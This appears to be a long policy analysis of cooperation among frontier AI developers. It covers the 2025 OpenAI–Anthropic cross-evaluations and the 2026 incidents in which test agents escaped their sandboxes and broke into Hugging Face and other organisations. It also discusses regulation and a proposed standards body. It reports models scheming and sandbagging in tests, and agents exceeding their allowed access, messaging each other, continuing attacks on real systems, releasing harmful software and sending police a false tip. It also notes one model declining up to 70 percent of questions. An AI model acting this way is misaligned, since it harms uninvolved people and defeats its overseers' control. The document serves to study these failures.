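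The campaign is an easy case for cooperation because every member loses customers to cheap copies. A member that warns the others about a copier's methods protects a market they all sell in. The companies' quick agreement to act together shows that the channel works when sharing information serves both safety and profit. It provides little evidence about whether a member would share a discovery that mainly helped a rival.

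Measures against copying can also make safety research harder. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Because this text is useful for training copies, companies usually hide the full version from users, and therefore from most outside researchers. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), whose contributors included researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, argues that reading a model's reasoning is a valuable but fragile way to detect intent to misbehave. Developers can still read the hidden reasoning, but outsiders have to rely on what developers report about it.

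### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models, and both published their findings on 27 August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The AI Track's *OpenAI and Anthropic Cross-Evaluate AI Models for Safety, Alignment, and Misuse Resistance* reports that the companies gave each other special access through their APIs, the interfaces that let outside software use a model. They also relaxed some safeguards outside the models, such as filters that block dangerous prompts before the model responds.

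Relaxing these filters let the testers see how a model behaved by itself, but the results therefore exaggerate what an ordinary user could have got the product to do.

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) examined models from both companies for several kinds of bad behaviour, including flattering users, helping them do harm, and acting to avoid being shut down. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which reason at length before answering, behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's own models overall. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with misuse. Every model except o3 had some tendency to tell users what they wanted to hear.

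In OpenAI's tests, the two companies' models handled uncertainty differently. The Claude models declined to answer as many as 70 percent of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, which reduced their false statements but also made them less useful. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered more often and were wrong more often. Which approach is safer depends on whether acting on a wrong answer would do more harm than getting no answer.

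The companies also used 13 scenarios designed by Apollo Research to test whether models would lie or deliberately underperform when their goals conflicted with their instructions. According to Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?*, the average rate of such scheming was below 25 percent, and reasoning models had both the highest and the lowest rates. The scenarios were deliberately extreme, so these rates don't show how often a model schemes in everyday use.

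ETCentric's *Anthropic and OpenAI Report Findings of Joint AI Safety Tests* (2025) reports that both companies' reasoning models resisted jailbreaks well and that GPT-4.1 was more susceptible.

Anthropic's favourable results for o3 are more credible because they came from a competitor with no commercial reason to publish them. The tests also had scientific value, because researchers tend to look for faults they have seen before and those at another company may think of new ones. VentureBeat's *OpenAI-Anthropic cross-tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* quotes Anthropic as saying that "no single research team can explore the full space" of useful tests.

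Both companies acknowledged the tests' limits. According to eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other's AI*, OpenAI said the tests measured what models were inclined to do and did not fully assess how anyone might come to harm. Anthropic called the science of such tests "new and far from mature." Its scenarios were simulated and often involved long conversations unlike ordinary use. Each company also knew its own models much better than the other's, which makes direct comparisons risky.

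It is unclear how much either company changed because of what its rival found. OpenAI (2025) pointed to GPT-5, which it said did better on problems such as flattery and false statements. But OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, within weeks of the tests, and had probably been working on these problems before then. Since all the tested models were already on sale, the tests could at best improve later models.

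The companies remained fierce competitors. That summer Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude, accusing it of breaking the terms of service, but said it would still provide access for safety tests. The two could therefore keep safety work separate from a commercial dispute, at least when the work required only access to a released product.

Regulators and customers can use the published findings as easily as the two companies can. Other developers and independent researchers could read about the results but could not repeat the tests under the same conditions, because they lacked the access the tests required.

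### Testing a rival's model before release

In September 2026, Musk proposed that competing developers test each other's models before release. This would go well beyond the 2025 exercise, because a developer could correct a fault before it harmed anyone. But the developer would also have to show competitors an unfinished product and give them some influence over its release date.

A rival may be a very good tester because it has the necessary experts and a strong motive to find faults, but it may not have a motive to report them honestly. In the earlier illustration, a tester in firm A's position would want to tell firm B about a serious fault if the two shared a reputation. If B's customers would switch to A, however, A would be better off keeping quiet and letting B release the model. A might instead exaggerate a harmless fault if doing so could delay B's release, especially in a close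 race.

Publication would discourage testers from staying silent about problems, since a tester that approved a model would look foolish if the model soon failed in an obvious way. The Forum's jailbreak scale might discourage them from exaggerating, because other experts could check their ratings. Using several rival testers for each model would help with both problems, although each additional tester would learn something about the product. The companies could also leave the tests to a joint body. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that three of them plan to create one for safety standards.

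### Published research

Published research reaches more people than either the Forum's channel or mutual testing. A 2024 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, counted 80 papers on preventing large-scale accidents and misuse that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024 (Delaney, Guest and Williams, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*).

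A later count by Strauss and colleagues, in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), used a much broader definition. They examined 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025, and classed 1,178, about one in eight, as work on safety and reliability. The companies increasingly concentrated on training models to behave well and testing them before release, and paid less attention to problems that appear once people use the product, such as bias.

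The second total includes universities, a longer period and many more subjects, so it does not show that safety research grew fifteenfold. Both totals are poor measures of how much a company shares, because one paper that provides an effective safeguard may be more useful than dozens that describe small experiments.

The pattern of subjects is more informative. Delaney and colleagues asked which kinds of safety research companies had reason to pursue, and expected three to remain neglected without outside support:

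- deliberately training models to misbehave so that researchers can study them
- preventing harm that arises when many AI systems interact
- designing systems that are safe from the start

The theory of public goods predicts this. The AI Safety Fund has since supported work on one of the neglected subjects, interacting AI systems. Its second round included projects at the University of Toronto and the Institute for Decentralized AI.

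The Forum itself publishes guidance that anyone can use. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* listed 18 issue briefs and five technical reports as of the end of July 2026, on subjects such as testing models for biological dangers and securing AI agents. These resemble the AVSC's documents on self-driving cars. They can save a newcomer time, but they don't disclose which safeguards failed at OpenAI or Google.

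Some results are too dangerous to publish. In March 2025 the Forum proposed three levels of disclosure for tests of whether a model could help with biological weapons. Companies would publish some information, give some only to trusted experts, and keep the rest private. For example, a developer might announce that it had tested whether a model could help make viruses, but show the questions and answers only to specialists. This is a sensible way to keep instructions away from terrorists. But the developer decides what belongs at each level, so it could also withhold results because they were embarrassing or useful to a competitor.

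## The agent break-ins of 2026

OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its models had caused a security incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models, working as agents that carry out long tasks by themselves, had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a test. The incident could help show whether one frontier developer's failure harms the others, but its effect is hard to isolate because several of them soon reported similar failures.

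### What happened

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, with weaker safeguards than it uses in its products. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of its models had solved before the incident. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that got stuck looked for the answers elsewhere. They reached the internet, which they were not supposed to do, exchanged messages about what they found, and broke into Hugging Face, where they obtained a limited amount of private data. They also took control of some of OpenAI's own research computers.

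Hugging Face reported the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. In late May, a team at OpenAI had already seen agents leaving each other messages and getting onto the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant this was. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and published a technical report in August. It also asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse only what the agents did between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

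Other incidents came to light over the next few months:

- On 30 July Anthropic reported that its models had gained access to the systems of three outside organisations during tests.
- Models from Meta and Google also escaped their test environments that summer, as Johnson noted.
- In late September OpenAI disclosed that its models had unexpectedly interacted with several US government websites, including those of the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, reports the company's claim that they saw only public information.
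- In October it emerged that Anthropic's models had tried to get into government sites and that one had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*.
- An OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health website, including a portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the government called the incident unacceptable and OpenAI's disclosure of it inadequate.

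OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work after the July incidents, and later began planning a joint standards body with Google.

The agents broke into organisations that had not agreed to take part in any test, so a developer bears the cost of the harm to them only if someone forces it to.

### A rival searches its own records

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to look for the same problem in its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says the company began searching on 23 July, two days after the announcement. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had gained access to a real organisation's systems. The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic had not noticed them, and neither had the two victims it could reach at first.

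Anthropic therefore learned a useful safety lesson from a rival for free. The announcement of 21 July was enough to start the search, five weeks before OpenAI published its full technical report. A company that recorded its tests could check for a similar problem without knowing how OpenAI's models worked. This kind of lesson was not passed on from Davis-Besse to Three Mile Island, and it would have helped Anthropic even if the two companies did not share a reputation.

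An earlier warning might have been even more useful. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement covers models that can act without human control, so it would have allowed OpenAI to tell the other members in late May. But OpenAI's own leaders had not yet understood the problem, so the company could hardly have warned its rivals. The FAA had also missed the pattern in its own reports before the collision in Washington.

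Anthropic commended OpenAI for publishing and urged other developers to search their own records. OpenAI had concluded that its incident was a failure of alignment as much as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, meaning that the models themselves had pursued the wrong aims. Anthropic thought its own incidents, by contrast, were closer to an operational mistake. Its testing partner's machines had an internet connection that neither Anthropic nor the partner knew about. Anthropic had told the models that there was no connection, so the models mistook real systems for part of the exercise.

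The distinction is reasonable, but Anthropic has an interest in drawing it, and some of the cases in its own account don't fit it neatly. The oldest of the three models kept attacking a company after recognising it was real. Another released harmful software that ran on 15 outside computers, and Anthropic says it should have behaved better whatever it believed. Only the newest model stopped once it realised where it was.

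The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautions in *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* that two disclosures in nine days "do not establish an industry pattern". The later reports about Meta and Google make a pattern more plausible.

### What regulators did

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that polices unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over risks to consumers. It then demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic, as Curi (2026) first reported in *Scoop*. According to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026), each demand ran to more than 50 pages and covered safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. On 26 October the agency also required executives at Anthropic to testify,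 and it sent similar demands to people at other AI companies. By early November it had taken no formal action against OpenAI or Anthropic.

One company's failure seems to have led the FTC to investigate several AI companies, though the order of events is uncertain. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* says only that the agency opened the inquiry in the summer. Axios reported that it began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in, while Infobae, following Reuters, traces it to the incidents reported since July. If Axios is right, the disclosure cannot have started the inquiry, though it may well have made the inquiry more serious.

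The FTC also wants to know about each company's own incidents, including those in which Anthropic's models went outside their tests. Andrew Ferguson, the agency's chair, said in September that companies must answer for harm done by their chatbots. He added that the records showed the systems following instructions, not acting by themselves. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's description of dangerous actions "that no human directed", but either way he holds each developer responsible for its own models.

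Another measure clearly affected companies that had done nothing wrong. A federal task force co-chaired by Ferguson has ordered all AI companies to report safety incidents immediately. Infobae cites Ars Technica's observation that OpenAI and Anthropic had sometimes been slow to report theirs. If those delays prompted the order, the whole industry has a new duty because of two companies, although reporting an incident is a small burden compared with having one.

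Eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October, claiming that ChatGPT harms minors. They did not sue its rivals over the same claim, and the case was unrelated to the break-ins.

Australia provides the best evidence that one developer's failure can bring regulation on the others. On 10 November the government announced that it would make safety rules compulsory for every frontier developer that wants to operate in the country. It released the recommendations of its review of the OpenAI incident on the same day. Under the plan, developers would have to:

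- keep their models secure throughout development and use
- identify and manage serious risks
- let independent experts evaluate their models
- report incidents rapidly
- publish their safety frameworks
- keep up with new standards as the technology changes

A new regulator would enforce these duties, with "significant penalties" for companies that break them. Google and Anthropic would face the same rules as OpenAI, although the review concerned an OpenAI agent. By contrast, when Waymo had trouble with roadworks, California restricted only Waymo.

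The Medicare incident may only have brought forward rules that Australia would have adopted anyway. A parliamentary committee had written to the prime minister on 12 October, and Piper Alderman finds that each of the six duties reflects a recommendation in that letter. The burden on rivals is also unknown, since the government has not published a bill, set a starting date or decided which companies count as frontier developers.

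A common rule can also benefit developers. OpenAI had called for mandatory national safety requirements in the United States in September. A developer that already takes precautions may welcome a rule that stops competitors from gaining time by skipping them, as regulation helps to do among drug companies.

The announcement of the Australian plan does not mention a protection that could affect cooperation, a limit on the government's use of volunteered information against the developer that provided it. The parliamentary committee wanted this limit, and the government has accepted the review's recommendation to explore something similar. American pilots report their own mistakes partly because the FAA offers them this kind of protection. Anthropic searched its records without being asked, published what it found, and within three months had to hand over documents about its incidents to a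 federal agency. That gives other developers a reason to search their own records less thoroughly.

The FTC's inquiry could also discourage outside scrutiny, because it extends to METR, which both companies have used to analyse their incidents. Research groups may hesitate to do such work if it draws them into a federal investigation.

### Whether customers left

Anthropic, a rival developer, took in more money in the quarter of the break-ins than in the previous two quarters together, so its customers did not abandon AI in large numbers. It took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, and $16.8 billion from July to September, according to a Bloomberg figure cited in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The sum matches, to within rounding, the $33.2 billion that the company later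 gave for the first nine months, as reported in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026).

But its growth did slow. Mowshowitz puts the increase from the second quarter to the third at 45 percent. Together with the half-year figure, this implies sales of about $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second. Sales therefore rose by about $6.9 billion in the second quarter but by only $5.2 billion in the third.

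Zvi explains the slowdown without mentioning the break-ins. He thinks customers disliked several of Anthropic's models and were impressed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and that the way Anthropic retained customers' data put some people off Fable 5. He also mentions claims that demand is weaker in the summer. This is one observer's judgement, but he adds that Anthropic did poorly compared with OpenAI in particular. If customers had been leaving OpenAI because of Hugging Face, Anthropic, its closest rival, should have been gaining ground.

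The quarterly total cannot rule out smaller effects. Some customers may have become warier of all AI agents while others moved from OpenAI to Anthropic. These effects would partly cancel out, as similar ones did in Bosch and colleagues' study of airlines. Anthropic also had only nine days to attract customers as the more careful company before it reported break-ins of its own.

### What investors made of it

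Investors still wanted to own shares in a frontier developer. When Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November, it priced them at $83, above the $70 to $78 it had expected, and raised $81.3 billion, which CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) describes as a record. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* that the shares closed their first day 17 percent above the offer price, while American share indexes fell to seven-month lows.

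The buyers knew about the break-ins, so they evidently did not consider them ruinous, but they might have paid more if the break-ins had never happened. An event study could measure the difference from share prices around OpenAI's announcement, but Anthropic had no listed shares in July. Google's parent and Meta did, but both earn most of their money from advertising, so even a large loss in AI might barely move their share prices.

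Choosing which companies to include in such a study is also hard. Brattle points out that AI news can affect companies in other industries, such as publishing and legal software, so an index that contains them could distort the result.

Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, might help. Before Anthropic had a share price, Mowshowitz used them to estimate that news of its third-quarter sales reduced the company's expected value by about 4 percent. Somebody could look for a similar movement on 21 July, although a few large bets can distort these markets.

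Anthropic has now made the argument from shared reputation to investors, telling them that a rival's failure could hurt it. American companies must list the risks to their business before they sell shares. In its filing of 26 October, for which it is legally answerable, Anthropic warned that "a significant safety incident involving any frontier AI could trigger broad reputational damage" to the industry. The passage, quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, also mentions a public backlash and sweeping new regulation, and it applies even if Anthropic's own models do no harm.

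The warning does not specify how likely or how large such a loss would be. Companies have good reason to list risks, since shareholders may sue over one they left out. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, notes in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that long lists are common. Anthropic's was still unusually long, at 93 of 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX.

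The same filing shows that Anthropic also expects people to judge it separately. The company warns that its own models might gain access to other organisations' systems. It also lists Dario Amodei's personal reputation as a risk, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

### What the public thought

After the incidents, a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC found that 64 percent of American adults thought AI was developing "too fast". Eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to make sure AI stays under human control, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

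These figures are high, but by themselves they do not show that the break-ins changed anyone's mind, because people might have given the same answers in June. Showing a change would require an earlier survey with the same questions, like the one the American Automobile Association had conducted before Uber's crash in Tempe.

The question was also about AI as a whole. To find out whether OpenAI's failure damaged trust in its rivals, a pollster would have to ask about each company by name. People who had never heard of Anthropic could not lose trust in it, but they might still support rules that applied to it.

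### Shared reputation or shared fault

Anthropic was responsible for break-ins of its own, so any harm it suffered may have had nothing to do with OpenAI's. When several firms make similar mistakes and each is harmed only by its own, they have a shared fault, which can look much like a shared reputation. Three comparisons could help distinguish the two.

| What to examine | If developers share a reputation | If they share only a fault |
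|---|---|---|
| Rivals from 21 to 30 July, before Anthropic's disclosure | They lose at once | They lose once their own incidents come out |
| A developer that had no incident | It loses too | It loses nothing, and may gain customers |
| Developers with worse incidents | They lose about as much as the rest | They lose more than the rest |

The first comparison is less decisive than it looks, because a well-informed customer might have guessed on 21 July that Anthropic tested its models in much the same way and had probably had the same trouble. That guess would have been correct, and it would have hurt Anthropic before the company disclosed anything.

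The second comparison is better. Suppose, with invented figures, that developers with break-ins lost 3 percent of their expected sales over the following year, and developers without any lost 1 percent. The 1 percent would be the cost of other firms' failures, after counting any customers who switched, and the other 2 percent would be the cost of a developer's own failures. But a developer can benefit from a clean record only if people believe it. Anthropic said in July that it was discussing an outside review with METR, which would have access to all the records. If METR did a similar review for a developer that had found no break-ins, customers and regulators would have a reason to treat that developer differently.

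The evidence from regulators is mixed. The FTC demanded that OpenAI and Anthropic answer questions about their own incidents, which fits a shared fault. Australia's plan would cover even a developer with a clean record, which fits a shared reputation. It also fits a third explanation, that the government learned something true about the technology. If agents from several companies can escape from a test, a rule for all developers is sensible even if the government can tell the companies apart.

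The two explanations give developers different reasons to cooperate. A developer that shares a reputation with its rivals gains by making them safer, while one that shares a fault with them gains by learning what went wrong there, because it probably has the same problem. Anthropic's search is direct evidence of the second benefit, whereas the evidence for the first is mainly a regulatory plan and a warning to shareholders. A developer that wants to keep receiving reports of its rivals' failures has a reason to publish its own, much as airlines contribute their flight records to see what others have learned.

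Researchers will be able to measure the costs better next time, because Anthropic now has a daily share price and AI makes up almost all of its business. If another developer has a serious incident while Anthropic has none, an event study could show within days whether investors expect Anthropic to lose or gain customers.

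## The plan for a joint AI standards body

On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body that would test the most powerful AI models before release. A week later, OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face. By September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning to set up such a body themselves. The Frontier Model Forum already lets its members share safety information voluntarily, but the new body would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents. The companies now plan to start without the government oversight that Hassabis wanted.

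### What Hassabis proposed

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis describes a race in which AI is advancing faster than anyone's understanding of it. The standards body he proposes would first choose a set of benchmarks and the scores that make a model "frontier-class". Models from any country could qualify, including open models, which anyone can download and run. Weaker models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt.

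Developers would give the body each frontier model up to 30 days before release. The body would test whether the model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and whether the model tried to deceive people or get around its safeguards. At first, the body would consult the developers about these tests. Later it would write its own secret tests, because a developer that knows the questions can train a model to answer them.

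Taking part would be voluntary until the tests proved reliable. After that, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. Hassabis also thought the body could coordinate a slowdown among developers if the danger became serious enough.

The industry would provide most of the money. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis nevertheless wanted independent experts to hold a majority of the board seats, and he hoped the body would be running before the end of the year.

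Other technology executives liked the idea. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reports that Microsoft's chief executive endorsed it and that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, called it "thoughtful". Even David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump who generally opposes regulating technology, preferred it to direct government regulation. Amodei wanted something stricter. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he preferred a federal agency like the FAA that could block model releases from its first day.

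Settled rules were in developers' own interest. After the government's order against Fable 5 in June, Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating with no established procedure. Hassabis told Axios the episode was "a bit of a wake-up call".

### The model for the plan

Hassabis based his proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) describes FINRA as a private non-profit, funded by its members' fees, that writes and enforces rules, licenses securities professionals and watches the markets for manipulation.

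Federal law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to join FINRA. FINRA can fine a firm that breaks its rules or expel it, which ends the firm's business with the public. This gives FINRA more direct power over brokers than INPO has over nuclear plants. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, must approve most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its punishments.

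FINRA has not always enforced its rules firmly. Kahn cites Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement there, who thinks its fines are too low and that some larger brokers find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply. FINRA can also warn investors by labelling a high-risk broker "restricted". It labelled nobody in the first year, although SLCG Economic Consulting found at least 13 firms that seemed to deserve the label. So a self-regulatory body may be lenient even when it can impose penalties and a government agency oversees it.

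### How the plan lost its government overseer

In July the Trump administration was considering a body much like the one Hassabis described, with the SEC overseeing it, according to a Bloomberg report that Kahn cites. The White House drafted an executive order, but the draft did not win enough support inside the administration (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*).

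According to 李's Chinese account of The Information's reporting, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the order stalled because Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, publicly opposed it. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before it would get further involved.

An OpenAI spokesperson said in September that the three companies had been talking since Hassabis published his proposal. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI collaborating with Google and Anthropic to address AI safety* quotes Lehane as saying OpenAI would help build a voluntary system "with or without government support". He added that such standards would "complement — not replace" mandatory federal ones.

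Amodei published his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. It proposed three steps, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026):

1. Outside evaluators would work inside AI companies.
2. The companies would coordinate the pace of development.
3. Countries would cooperate on the same problem.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals. Altman promised that OpenAI would match it by giving independent evaluators "employee-like access". Hassabis said the details needed work but the direction was right.

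Evaluators with that much access could catch a danger that Hassabis's 30-day review would miss. A reviewer who saw only models ready for release would not have been watching the test in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The second step needs a coordinator, a role Hassabis had already suggested for his standards body. A joint slowdown would also raise antitrust problems.

On 24 September The Information reported that the three companies intended to go ahead without government oversight. They had tentatively named the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The people they were considering as leaders reportedly included Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden. They had not yet approached all the candidates.

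The candidates for scientific adviser show how hard it is to find experts with no ties to the industry. One was Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback and sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. Another was Beth Barnes, the head of METR. If Barnes were chosen and METR wanted to become a certified auditor, it would have to apply to the body she was advising.

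The companies had apparently not launched the body by early December. Hassabis was still campaigning for common standards. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reports that he gave up running Google's AI work in August, remained chair of Google DeepMind, and planned to spend more time on policy. On 4 December he spoke at Buckingham Palace in support of voluntary principles that the king was launching with the industry's help.

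### What the body would do

李 describes four planned functions:

- supporting outside tests of models before release
- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- working out how developers should carry out the safety promises they have already made
- certifying independent auditors

The companies had not decided whether the body would also test models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, already does some of this testing. Some members of the working group thought the center lacked the resources to keep up and wanted to add tests of their own, but they had not settled how to divide the work. Testing also carries risks, as the break-ins during Anthropic's tests showed. A joint body that ran dangerous tests for several companies would need to be at least as careful as the most careful of them.

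Membership was also undecided. The working group did not expect to include Meta or most developers of open models in the first round, though the standards might apply to them later if their models became capable enough. The body would write the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation. Stan adds that nobody had set out what enforcement powers it would have.

### The White House accord

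Five days after The Information's report, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models during training and use, and make sure they do not break into other systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor should check it independently. An independent committee of the company's board should receive their reports and make sure the company corrects any problems.

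The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" but announced no means of enforcing it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* reports that the signatories agreed it might make sense to turn the measures into law over time.

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December 2026. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have their board committees meet by then. These deadlines make it easier to notice a company that does nothing, but not one that hires an undemanding auditor, since the auditor reports to the company's own board.

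| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | Standards Authority, as reported | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules | FINRA, with the SEC's approval | A body with a mostly independent board | A body that the three companies are setting up | Each company, with regular joint meetings on standards |
| Who must take part | Almost every firm that trades for the public | Nobody at first, then anyone deploying a frontier model in the US | Undecided | Nobody, though six companies signed |
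| Who checks | FINRA | The body, with federal agencies and laboratories | Outside testers and auditors, perhaps also the body | An auditor hired by each company |
| Who can punish | FINRA and the SEC | Unspecified, but a model that failed could not enter the US market once tests were compulsory | Not set out | Nobody |
| Which agency oversees it | The SEC | An unnamed federal agency | None | None |

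The two voluntary schemes could support each other. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord provides no common auditor or testing method, so each company could choose whichever auditor and method suited it. If the Standards Authority certified auditors and the signatories agreed to use only those, they would be less free to pick a lenient one. The accord also includes Meta and xAI, which are not among the three companies planning the Authority.

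### Whether the leaders would write rules against their rivals

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. eNCA's *AI giants pursue self-regulation as safety fears mount* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI does need guardrails, and that the dispute is over who writes them and whose interests they protect. Consistent with this position, Cohere later joined OpenAI and Anthropic in signing a November declaration in which governments and companies promised to develop and follow common technical standards, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Google and Meta did not sign it.

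A rule can exclude smaller companies without mentioning them if it is expensive to follow. Suppose, with invented figures, that meeting the standards costs $20 million a year. That is 0.05 percent of sales for a developer that sells $40 billion a year, but 5 percent for one that sells $400 million. Hassabis's exemption for weaker models answers part of this objection, but it would not help a small company that reached the frontier, or one whose customers demanded a certificate that the rules did not require.

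The leading AI developers have rivals they would like to hold back. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute says in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that many of these companies' views on safety are genuine, but that the companies are commercially vulnerable. Mozilla estimated in a report that the best open models were only a little over four months behind the leading closed American ones, and customers can often run the open models more cheaply.

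But if only the leaders had to wait 30 days before each release, they would lose about a quarter of that four-month lead. The charge of exclusion is therefore more serious if the rules also cover open models, as Hassabis's proposal would allow. A closed developer can meet many safety requirements by putting filters around its model, and can withdraw the model if the filters fail. An open developer can do neither once people have downloaded its model, so the same test could be much harder for it to pass.

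That may be fair, because a dangerous model that nobody can withdraw is a greater risk. But open developers therefore need a say in how the body weighs that risk against the benefits of open models. Hassabis offered them places on the board, but the planned Standards Authority has not announced a board or membership rules. 李 reports that some people in the industry fear the authority will become a barrier to entry and shut open developers out of writing the standards.

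Meta and Nvidia have objected for other reasons. Huang called Amodei's warnings and the accompanying predictions of catastrophe "irresponsible", and said there was no conflict between innovation and safety. He also has an obvious interest, since AI companies that slowed down might buy fewer of his chips. Yet both he and Zuckerberg signed the White House accord, which Zuckerberg called a start. They may accept audits when each company hires its own auditor, but object mainly to a common body with power over them.

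Leaving Meta out would weaken the new body. Meta disclosed a testing incident of its own in the summer, so it could share lessons with the members and learn from them. It could also release a model immediately while the members waited for their tests to finish. The members might still accept this if a failure by one of them would harm them more than the delay, but they would have less reason to agree to strict rules.

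### Rules without penalties

Critics also object that voluntary promises are too weak. Senator Bernie Sanders wants binding international rules instead of voluntary standards. Kahn reports that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, criticised Hassabis's proposal for being voluntary. Bengio understood the practical case for this, but he wanted independent audits and a clear plan for making the scheme compulsory.

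Hassabis's original proposal addressed much of Bengio's objection, because it would eventually have required models to pass the tests before reaching American customers. The three companies cannot impose that requirement alone. Lehane replied that their standards would not replace federal ones, but Congress or the president would have to create the federal standards. Duball reports that Trump still opposed such legislation and that Congress was at an impasse.

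A member that broke its promises might still face consequences. Customers could ask for proof that an approved auditor had checked its models, and the FTC could act if the company had misled the public about its safety. The Standards Authority would begin with plans to certify auditors, whereas Responsible Care, the chemical industry's program, went without compulsory outside checks for more than a decade. That is an advantage, provided that failing an audit has consequences.

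### Which functions would produce shared research

Testing is the function most likely to add to safety research. Testers have to work out which tasks show that a model could help someone make a virus, and how to tell deception from an honest mistake. If the body published its methods, any developer could use them. It would have to keep some test questions secret, but it could still tell each developer what that developer's model had done wrong.

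The body would learn more if it tested models itself, because it could then see the same fault appear at several companies, as MITRE's analysts can when they examine flight records from many airlines. If it only set standards for outside testers, each tester might see just one company's models and miss the pattern.

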